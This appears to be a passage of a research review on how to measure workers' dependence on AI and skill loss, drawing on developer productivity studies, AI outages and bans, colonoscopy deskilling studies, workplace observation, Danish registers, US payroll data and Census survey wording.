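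Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't by itself establish dependence. Bowley (2026), in the practitioner's blog post *METR's developer productivity research*, reads the refusals as a sign that developers have become so reliant on AI that they won't work without it, which is fair as a statement about reliance. But one developer compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and a person used to Uber still knows how to walk. Someone who turns down $50 an hour expects to work more slowly or less pleasantly without AI, and that expectation is evidence that working without it has a disadvantage. It doesn't show whether the person writes worse code alone than a year earlier, or how soon they would regain their earlier skill.

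The ten returning developers come closest to providing an answer, because they did some tasks without AI in both rounds and METR has published both data sets. But they chose the tasks themselves, and more selectively the second time, so a change in their unaided speed could reflect either easier tasks or a change in skill.

Even with full cooperation, METR's study would lack a comparison with developers who had never used AI. Its developers switched between AI and no AI from task to task, so it compares people who have AI today with the same kind of people who lack it today. The more skill people lose, the more useful AI appears under this design. In the benefits office, the design would compare 96 letters with 84 and show a gain of 12 from AI, although the office is only 6 letters better off than if it had never bought the system.

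METR lists six ways to continue. It aims to learn how much AI speeds up software work, especially AI research, so a proposal can suit METR but be of little use for studying dependence.

| METR's proposal | What it does about selection | What it offers a study of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept a brief spell without AI | A measure of the immediate fall, not of recovery |
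| Observational data, such as code records and transcripts | Nobody has to give anything up | Little or no unassisted work to observe |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Heavy users can take part | Self-reports, which misjudged even the direction in 2025 |
| Fixed tasks that researchers set | Developers can't hold tasks back | Comparable tasks that researchers can repeat every year |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Requires no developers | The AI's skill, but not the person's |
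| Assigning whole developers, not single tasks, to AI or no AI | Less choice between tasks, but more people may refuse to join | A withdrawal test, if the assignment lasts long enough |

Fixed tasks look like the best choice for a long program. They are less realistic than the developers' own work, which made METR's first study unusual, but realism matters less when the question is whether the same person does the same kind of task worse than last year. Assigning whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would be closest to the withdrawal test, but METR expects this to make recruitment harder and to detect effects less reliably.

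METR's later work has moved toward evidence that can be collected without volunteers. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the transcripts that coding agents leave behind. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. The estimate has no comparison group, and even if it is right, it doesn't show what those researchers could still do if the agents stopped.

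### Outages, bans and suspensions

When an AI service fails or a government blocks it, even people who would decline to take part in an experiment lose access, including the heaviest users and the people METR could no longer recruit. Such an event works as a *natural experiment* if it removes AI from some people and not from others, for reasons unrelated to how skilled they are. The affected users must also lack an equally good substitute, because otherwise they lose very little.

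In the best-studied case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It measured the change in activity in Italy from the last four-day stretch before the ban to the first four working days after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

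Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Output rose among less experienced programmers, who were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban, though the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that ChatGPT was unreliable at harder programming tasks and that beginners had been losing time on its mistakes. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

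The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a different main result. It found that the chance of a developer with an organizational affiliation publishing a software release fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered, while total activity showed no systematic change. The later paper replaces this one, but the contrast is a reason for caution with any interruption study, since the ban looked harmful or helpful depending on which users and which output the researchers counted.

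Italy's ChatGPT ban provides little evidence about dependence. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began, so professionals had had little time to lose skills. Programmers could also get around the ban by hiding their location with a virtual private network, and there is some evidence that Italians did. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available throughout, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on language models in software development, points out that an earlier study of a ban covered only its immediate aftermath.

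People relied on AI far more by November 2025, when a failure at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and other services. News reports described how much office work had come to depend on ChatGPT, but they did not measure this dependence. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite the outage in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* as a reason for staging their own interruption. They asked frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people completed the study, six of them students, and there was no comparison group.

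The diaries describe the disruption in more detail than output counts do. Participants put tasks off until they could use AI again, or dropped them. They accepted rougher writing, found ordinary web searches laborious, and misjudged how long things would take. One worked overtime. They were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because asking felt like imposing, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. Several also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Oh et al. interpret the gaps as signs that people had rearranged their work around AI, and caution against reading them as lost skill.

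Selection affected even this study. One student said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The study therefore didn't observe the part of her work that depended most on ChatGPT.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 seems similar to the Italian ban, but there seems to be no published study of how it affected anyone's work. According to *Grounded*, a newsletter account, Anthropic released the model on 9 June and received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not enforce this selectively, so it disabled Fable 5 for everyone, and by 9:59 pm requests to the model returned an error.

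Such a study would have found little dependence, because users had had the model for only three days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also said that all its other models would stay available, and the error message pointed users to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Users therefore lost the newest model but still had AI. Because the model became unavailable to all customers at once, researchers would also have had to compare firms that had already switched to Fable 5 with firms that had not, and early switchers are not typical. The episode is better evidence of how suddenly supply can stop, since a government order took a widely available model out of service in under five hours. An office whose software worked only with that model would have had no more warning than that.

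### What a few days cannot show

A short interruption shows how an organization copes on its first day without AI. Researchers can see which work stops, whether anybody can find the old templates, whom people call, and how quickly they turn to another provider. Managers often don't know these things until a system fails.

Researchers can learn little from the same days about the months that would follow if the AI stayed off. People who expect the AI back on Monday postpone whatever is hardest without it, and a team can cover a week's gap with overtime, so a short outage can understate the harm of a permanent loss. It can also overstate the harm, because much of the first day's chaos comes from surprise and would fade as people adjusted. Two benefits offices might each clear 30% fewer claims on the day their AI fails, even if one would be back to normal in a month and the other would first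 have to hire and train people for a year. Data from a one-day outage wouldn't show that difference.

Relearning is too slow to measure during most interruptions. In the invented example from the models of skill, a caseworker who stops delegating altogether makes up about a tenth of her shortfall each month. She would make up 9% of it during a ban as long as Italy's, and little more than 1% in four days, which is too little for any test to detect.

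Researchers can learn more from the next outage than they did from past ones if they prepare. Suppose thirty offices already take the same drafting test every spring and record which AI provider they use. If one provider fails, the offices using other providers serve as a comparison group, the earlier tests give a baseline for each office, and the team has tasks ready to hand out that afternoon. But the team can't keep the AI off after the outage ends. For that, it would need planned periods without AI, or organizations that give up a system for good, as the Finnish firm did with its accounting software. If someone had tested the firm's accountants on the day they lost the software and every few months afterwards, we would know how long they took to relearn the work.

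## Repeated measurement of people at work

Endoscopy clinics have unintentionally come close to running such tests. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches a patient's large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. When the AI is off, the detection rate measures the doctor's unassisted performance on ordinary patients, without the need for a separate test.

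### Poland and Japan

The fall in detection that *The enrichment paradox* cites comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial of AI in cancer screening, so doctors had the system's help on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared diagnostic examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after the change. Nineteen doctors found growths in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

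Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center had AI in half its examination rooms and spread patients evenly between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises with each success and falls with each failure. In a simple version with a target of 25%, an examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that finds nothing subtracts 0.25, so the total stays roughly level when the doctor just meets the target.

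Detection of adenomas without AI did not decline in Japan. It seems to have improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was introduced, and it stayed about the same among the others.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the Polish study compares two levels while the Japanese one follows a trend. A drop in the first weeks followed by three steady years would stand out in a comparison of levels but could be hard to see in a trend.

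### Possible reasons for the difference

Older patients and men have more adenomas. After the AI arrived, the Polish patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62) and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. If the share aged 60 or over fell from 55% to 49%, which would fit the medians, the detection rate would fall by a little over one percentage point. The additional men would raise it by about half a point. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and this barely changed their result. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before the AI arrived and 40% after.

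Switching the AI on and off by date makes patients on AI days comparable with patients on other days in the same months, but the main comparison is between autumn and winter, and the study did not randomly assign patients to a season. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also finds it unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all of the later patients without AI. The Japanese matching has a similar gap, because it makes patients with and without AI alike but doesn't make the patients of 2023 resemble those of 2021.

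A heavier workload might also explain the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the four centers used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have detected less because they were busier and more tired. But the study counts only diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Each center also contributed between 197 and 201 examinations before the AI arrived, which is oddly even for four separate clinics and may mean that something other than demand set the number. A different kind of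 patient from the waiting lists seems at least as likely an explanation as fatigue. The time each doctor spent withdrawing the camera would help to settle this, since a hurried doctor looks for less time, but the researchers did not have that data.

On the days when doctors used AI that same winter, they found growths in 25.3% of 734 examinations. This is 2.9 percentage points more than on the days without AI, but 3.1 points less than before anyone had the AI. Detection may therefore have fallen on both kinds of day, although the 3.1-point difference could be chance. Unusual patients or a heavier schedule would lower detection on both, and so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study included no Polish centers that lost the screening program but never received the AI, which would have made a good comparison group.

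The same figures raise a problem for trials of the AI itself. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, points out in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* (2025) that doctors in earlier trials may have performed worse than usual without AI because they used it in their other examinations. Those trials would then overstate what the AI adds, as METR's comparison of tasks with and without AI could. A pooled analysis of 20 such trials found a gain of 8.1 points. Doctors in some trials had used AI between examinations and doctors in others had not, as Zhou notes, so nobody can yet say how much of that gain is overstated.

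The doctors' initial skill doesn't reconcile the two countries either. In Poland, the centers that had detected the most lost the most:

| Polish center | Before the AI | After, on days without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

(The changes come from the unrounded rates.) UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes from this pattern that the best doctors declined the most. That goes too far, because the pattern is across centers, and most doctors did too few examinations to have a reliable individual rate. Some of the pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a center that happened to have a very good autumn would tend to have a more ordinary winter. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the two weaker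 centers, and they fell slightly. In Japan, the stronger doctors did best. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, attributes the Polish fall especially to less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Continued practice can't explain much of the difference, because doctors in both countries kept working without AI about half the time. But that practice limits what we can learn from either study about places where the AI is always on. If regular practice preserves skill, as most of the models of reliance predict, doctors who use AI on every patient should lose more skill than either group did.

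The remaining issue is the length of follow-up. Osmani asked whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had just changed their habits. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, suggest that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. An eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists' eyes move less across the screen when the AI is on, and a doctor might keep that habit on a day without the AI.

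A change of habit would still be deskilling if it lowers unassisted performance. But a doctor might drop a habit within days, whereas relearning how to recognize a flat, pale growth could take much longer. Only the loss of that skill would make a clinic seriously dependent on its AI. To distinguish a changed habit from a lost skill, researchers have to take the AI away from doctors and keep measuring their unassisted performance.

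### Detection after the AI is gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured the same 13 doctors repeatedly at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

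| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group showed a lasting gain or loss. By the researchers' count, six of the thirteen doctors ended lower than they began, five ended higher and two were unchanged.

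This is the closest we have to a replication of the Polish study, and it is only moderately precise. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of 2 or 3 points would be easy to miss. The figures for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were still learning the job, so forgetting and learning could have cancelled out. The study would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never had the AI, as Wang and Baiocchi's formula implies. The doctors also judged the size of the polyps themselves, and a beginner who overestimates sizes will appear to detect more.

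Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. This explanation would fit the results from both countries, but it remains a guess. The last Norwegian phase lasted for months, so a dip in the first two weeks might not show in its average. Plotting detection week by week after AI is removed, with enough doctors to reduce random variation, would show whether there was a dip and how fast detection recovered. Nearly all research on dependence so far lacks such a direct measurement of recovery.

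A steady detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in Japan found more cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. It argues that such small numbers may reflect chance or unrecorded differences between patients, and that AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw the cancers because they were so large, averaging about 2 centimeters. Doctors found nearly as many high-grade adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The published percentages (3.0% and 4.6%) differ more, apparently because they are shares of all growths found and not of patients.

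The dispute is about what AI does while it is on, but it also matters for measuring skill. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. If the doctors lost any skill, it was mostly the ability to find small, early growths.

Reviewers have drawn modest conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence from colonoscopy inconsistent. Budzyń's team describe their own work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and others. A small, quick and reversible fall in performance seems plausible among doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but nobody has yet shown a lasting one. The doctors in these studies mostly learned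 the job before AI arrived (the Japanese researchers excluded examinations by novices), so the studies provide little evidence about people who have never worked without it.

### Quality records as a baseline

These researchers didn't have to persuade clinics to start measuring their doctors, because the clinics already kept records. In Poland, two of them reviewed descriptions of past examinations in 2022 and copied the details onto a form. The Norwegians used Gastronet, a national registry that already collected the reason for each examination, the doctor's findings and the patient's experience. At Stanford, Zhou writes, a quality program routinely reports each endoscopist's detection rate and withdrawal time. A program like that provides a baseline for measuring the effects of any AI the clinic buys later, even if nobody was thinking about deskilling when the program began.

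Routine records also allow much larger studies. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where 42 randomly selected facilities had the AI and 97 others served as controls. The study was about the benefits of AI, but it has the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. If the 42 facilities ever lose the system or turn it off on some days, the same records could show how well their doctors detect adenomas without it.

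Several features make colonoscopy records suitable for repeated measurement. Every examination has a countable result, and the record names the doctor. The detection rate predicts an outcome patients care about. The records began before the AI was introduced, and doctors kept doing some examinations without it afterwards, on patients they had not chosen for being easy. Researchers can still study an occupation that lacks one of these features, but they have to supply what is missing.

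Airline pilots are probably the closest parallel, since they repeat simulator checks throughout their careers and an examiner can ask them to fly by hand. But the checks are infrequent, and a pass can hide a slight decline each year. Researchers can compare radiologists' recorded readings of screening mammograms with later cancers, though this takes years. Software developers have archives of code from before AI, but researchers can seldom tell from a line of code how much help its writer had. In a benefits office, appeals expose some wrongful refusals, but not those of claimants who never appeal, and claimants who are overpaid by mistake have no reason to complain.

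In all of these occupations, the cheapest improvement would be to record whether the AI was on. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular periods with the AI off. Their aim is patient safety, but this would also produce the data for a long study at almost no extra cost. Without a record of when the AI was in use, a detection rate that stays at 28% for five years could mean either that doctors kept their skill or that the AI replaced it.

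### Watching the work

Detection rates can show a decline without showing how it happened. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer at a North American hospital system with five sites. A good plan delivers enough radiation to destroy the tumor while sparing the organs around it. The hospital system had recently introduced an AI system, called RadPlan in the paper, that drafts these plans for staff to review and adjust.

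The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers logged the use of RadPlan and held 24 interviews in early, middle and late rounds. They also ran five workshops and, in 52 sessions, sat beside staff who were thinking aloud as they worked.

RadPlan was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But the observers noticed that a dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. Her plans remained acceptable, so an error count would not have detected this change. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. One expected to struggle with her caseload without RadPlan.

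Some of the ways people protected their skills were also hard to see from outside. One participant drew up a plan without the AI every week to stay in practice. Another held a weekly session of manual work and officially listed it as "quality assurance for AI validation". A researcher with access only to the hospital's records would mistake this practice for work on the AI. Staff also relied on the AI selectively. A senior doctor ignored it in a case with unusual anatomy, while less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. A department-wide average for reliance would hide these differences.

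The study is weaker as evidence that skill was lost. It relies mostly on self-reports, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own performance. The researchers report that a couple of dosimetrists, whom they asked to make a plan from scratch during a workshop, took longer than they used to. The researchers call the exercise informal and give no times, so the comparison seems to rest on memory. Some of the labels on the quotations also don't match the list of participants. A remark that the text attributes to one of these dosimetrists carries a physicist's label, and two other people quoted are not on the list.

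The workshops may also have shaped the answers. Once a respected colleague has said that his intuition is "rusting", others may start to look for the same decline in themselves. Partway through the year, after staff had voiced concerns, the researchers added a display to RadPlan that showed who had changed earlier plans and why. This was a reasonable response to people who had asked for help, but it means that later interviews reflect the combined effects of the AI and the display.

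The classic model for this method is the sociologist Stephen Barley's 1980s study of radiology departments in two American hospitals as they began to use CT scanners. Barley found that similar machines led to different divisions of work between radiologists and technicians. Because he had two hospitals to compare, he could see that the technology alone had not determined the outcome. Ehsan and colleagues had five sites but present them as one setting. If dosimetrists at one site had kept drafting alternatives while those at another stopped, the reason might be a supervisor's rule or a caseload target, which a hospital can change more easily than the AI.

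Observation is most useful to a long program when it helps researchers decide what to count. They wouldn't think to track the number of alternative plans per patient, or the seconds between opening a draft and approving it, without having watched someone work. One doctor in the study already treats three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case with the AI off. Once researchers know a number matters, they can often get it from the system's logs for thousands of cases. They can then return for a few weeks of observation each year to check that it still means the same thing.

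### Different people in each wave

Repeating a measurement isn't enough to make a study usefully longitudinal. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. They also report that people turned to AI most for difficult problems, while their confidence that they could verify the solutions declined.

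The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, whom the researchers recruited from classes, mailing lists and lab activities. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave had not been in the first, and at least 13 did not take part in the third. The paper calls this a panel, but it compares each wave's totals and does not follow individuals across waves. The share of women went from 48% to 33% to 61%, and the share of students from 43% to 61%.

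With numbers this small, turnover alone could produce the reported rise in daily AI use. In the first wave, 11 of 21 people used AI daily, and in the third, 22 of 23 did. The same figures would result if the ten people who didn't use AI daily had dropped out and twelve newcomers had joined, eleven of them daily users, even if nobody's habits had changed. Turnover probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because AI use was rising nearly everywhere at the time, but the data can't show how much it explains.

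The study also provides little evidence about skill. Participants rated for themselves whether a solution was right and whether they could prove it, and the researchers did not test whether they could find a mistake. The only objective measure was the researchers' marking of four mathematics problems. Participants could use ChatGPT on these, so their scores don't measure unassisted performance. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the harder ones. The first three percentages are consistent with 21 respondents and the last with 23, so the same people may not have answered all four problems.

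Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the work a pilot. Several would have been easy to avoid. Each participant could have chosen a private code word and entered it at every wave, so that the researchers could link the answers without knowing any names. They could then have reported the people who answered all three times separately from the newcomers, and checked whether those who left had used AI differently from those who stayed. They could also have tested the skill the paper is about by giving participants one more problem per wave to solve without AI, with a deliberate error to find.

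## Population registers, recurring surveys and cohort studies

The German campus survey failed as a panel because the researchers couldn't tell which people had answered before. Danish researchers don't have this problem because every resident has a personal identification number. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can use it to connect someone's survey answers to years of records on their jobs and pay. These records cover far more people than any team could observe at work, but employers and tax offices don't record how well someone works without AI.

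### Survey answers linked to Danish employment records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used these records to see whether people who take up AI chatbots fare differently at work. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers to a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 completed it each time. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, journalists, software developers, office clerks, accountants, financial advisors, legal staff, and workers in marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support. Within each occupation, they drew workplaces at random and invited everyone there who did that job, so they could check one person's account of the employer's AI policy against a colleague's.

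Fewer than a quarter of the people Humlum and Vestergaard invited answered, which would be worrying in most surveys. But the registers hold the age, earnings and wealth of those who didn't reply, and the respondents resembled them on these measures. The researchers also randomly varied the reward for taking part. The findings didn't shift with the reward, whereas they should have if reluctant participants used AI differently from eager ones.

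To estimate effects, they compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This design, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out any gap that existed beforehand, and Kreitmeir and Raschky also used it to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. In the registers, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers didn't. The records go back to 2008 and show that this gap existed before chatbots were available. With only a single survey, researchers might have attributed it to AI.

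By December 2024, chatbot use had made almost no difference to average earnings or hours. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2% when pooled and 3% when calculated month by month. Averages over thousands of people can be this precise even though individual earnings changes have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Daily users and people who claimed to save over an hour a day showed no effect either.

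The clearest change was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or clerical work. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may give newcomers access to expertise they would otherwise lack. These newcomers are particularly interesting for research on dependence because someone who enters IT support with a chatbot's help may learn the job that way, or may need the chatbot for as long as they hold it. Their pay would look the same in both cases, but a short test without AI, sent to the same digital mailbox, could begin to distinguish the two groups.

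A longer study would have trouble with its comparison group, though. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought them and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had used one by late 2024. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, a tenth reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. If AI affects users and non-users equally, comparing them won't reveal the effect, a problem economists call the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard argue from several indirect checks that such spillovers had minimal effects on earnings and employment. Their checks don't cover skill, and a caseworker who never uses the AI may still end up less skilled if her office drops its training course.

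### Fewer young people on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses more recent records, but they don't show which workers use AI. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then counted employees of different ages in each group.

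Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. This means that young people's employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three, though readers can easily mistake the figure for a 19% fall in jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing them faster.

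An accountant's job differs from a roofer's in many ways besides exposure to AI, so other causes are possible. One is remote work. Young employees may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. There, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, and 15 points less after an adjustment for remote work. The pattern also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, including bank tellers and receptionists. One team defines junior employees by role and the other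 by age, so part of the dispute may be about measurement.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18 points shrink to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' job prospects. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

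The payroll figures also don't match national data well. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points at ADP's clients but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. In education, health and public administration, which includes our benefits office, exposed occupations fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but were ahead by 25 in the household survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference. Until someone resolves it, I would not apply the 19% figure to public agencies.

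In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found declining employment among young people in exposed occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. That counts against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. Firms could still have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they already used it. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones.

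### What payroll data can and cannot show

If a profession takes on a fifth fewer people in their early twenties, about ten years later it will have about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience, unless it recruits older people in the meantime. Researchers can see such a shortage coming in payroll data long before an office needs supervisors who can draft a letter without AI. An office that wants to return to human drafting will face much the same shortage whether AI or remote work reduced the hiring of trainees.

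The same data can't show what the remaining people can do. Suppose three benefits offices each hire two trainees a year instead of four. In the first, the trainees spend their first year writing letters without AI. In the second, they only correct AI drafts and never learn to write a letter themselves. In the third, the trainees learn well, but the older caseworkers have forgotten half of what they knew. Headcount, hours and pay could be identical in all three offices.

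Wages are not a reliable measure of how well people work without AI. Employers pay for the work that gets done, including with AI, so until the AI fails they have no reason to cut the pay of someone whose unassisted performance has fallen. Unemployment figures are an even less direct measure. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many unemployed people never apply for benefits, and that factors such as natural disasters and seasonal trends affect the numbers.

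American administrative data could still become more like Denmark's register, which records everyone's occupation every month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*, some observers want more US states to collect workers' occupations when employers file their unemployment insurance taxes. Researchers could then count trainees in each occupation across a whole state without depending on one company's clients.

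### A question that changed mid-series

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any business function", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts adoption at around 9% in mid-2025, and the think tank EIG gives 17.3% for November under the new wording. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the rate then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026.

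Most of the jump probably comes from the wording. A furniture maker that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November. But some firms did start using AI that autumn, and the two published numbers don't show how many. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an unnamed Census economist opposed the change because it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, thought the new wording was better anyway, and I think both were right.

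The standard remedy is for the bureau to ask both questions for a while, giving a random part of its sample the old wording and everyone else the new one in the same weeks. Suppose the old question gave 10% in the previous round and now gives 10.5%, while the new one gives 17.5%. About half a point of the increase is then growth, and 7 points come from the wording. The old question would need only a small share of the survey's sample of about 1.2 million firms, because 5,000 answers would give a margin of error of roughly one percentage point.

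One overlap isn't enough, because the gap between the two questions' results can change. If AI spreads faster in accounting and marketing than in production, the 7-point gap will grow. Repeating the old question once a year would show this. The bureau has also run two supplements, one asking about a broader set of AI technologies and the other about a broader set of business functions. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that both found higher adoption than the main question did. They may allow a rough reconstruction of the earlier years. The same analysis warns against comparing American and European rates directly, since the European Union's survey asks about eight specific technologies and probably picks up uses that a single general question misses.

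A program that tests caseworkers every spring will need new test files when the benefit rules change and the old ones go out of date. If it replaces all of them at once, it can't tell whether scores fell because the caseworkers got worse or because the new files are harder. It should replace a few each year and keep the rest.

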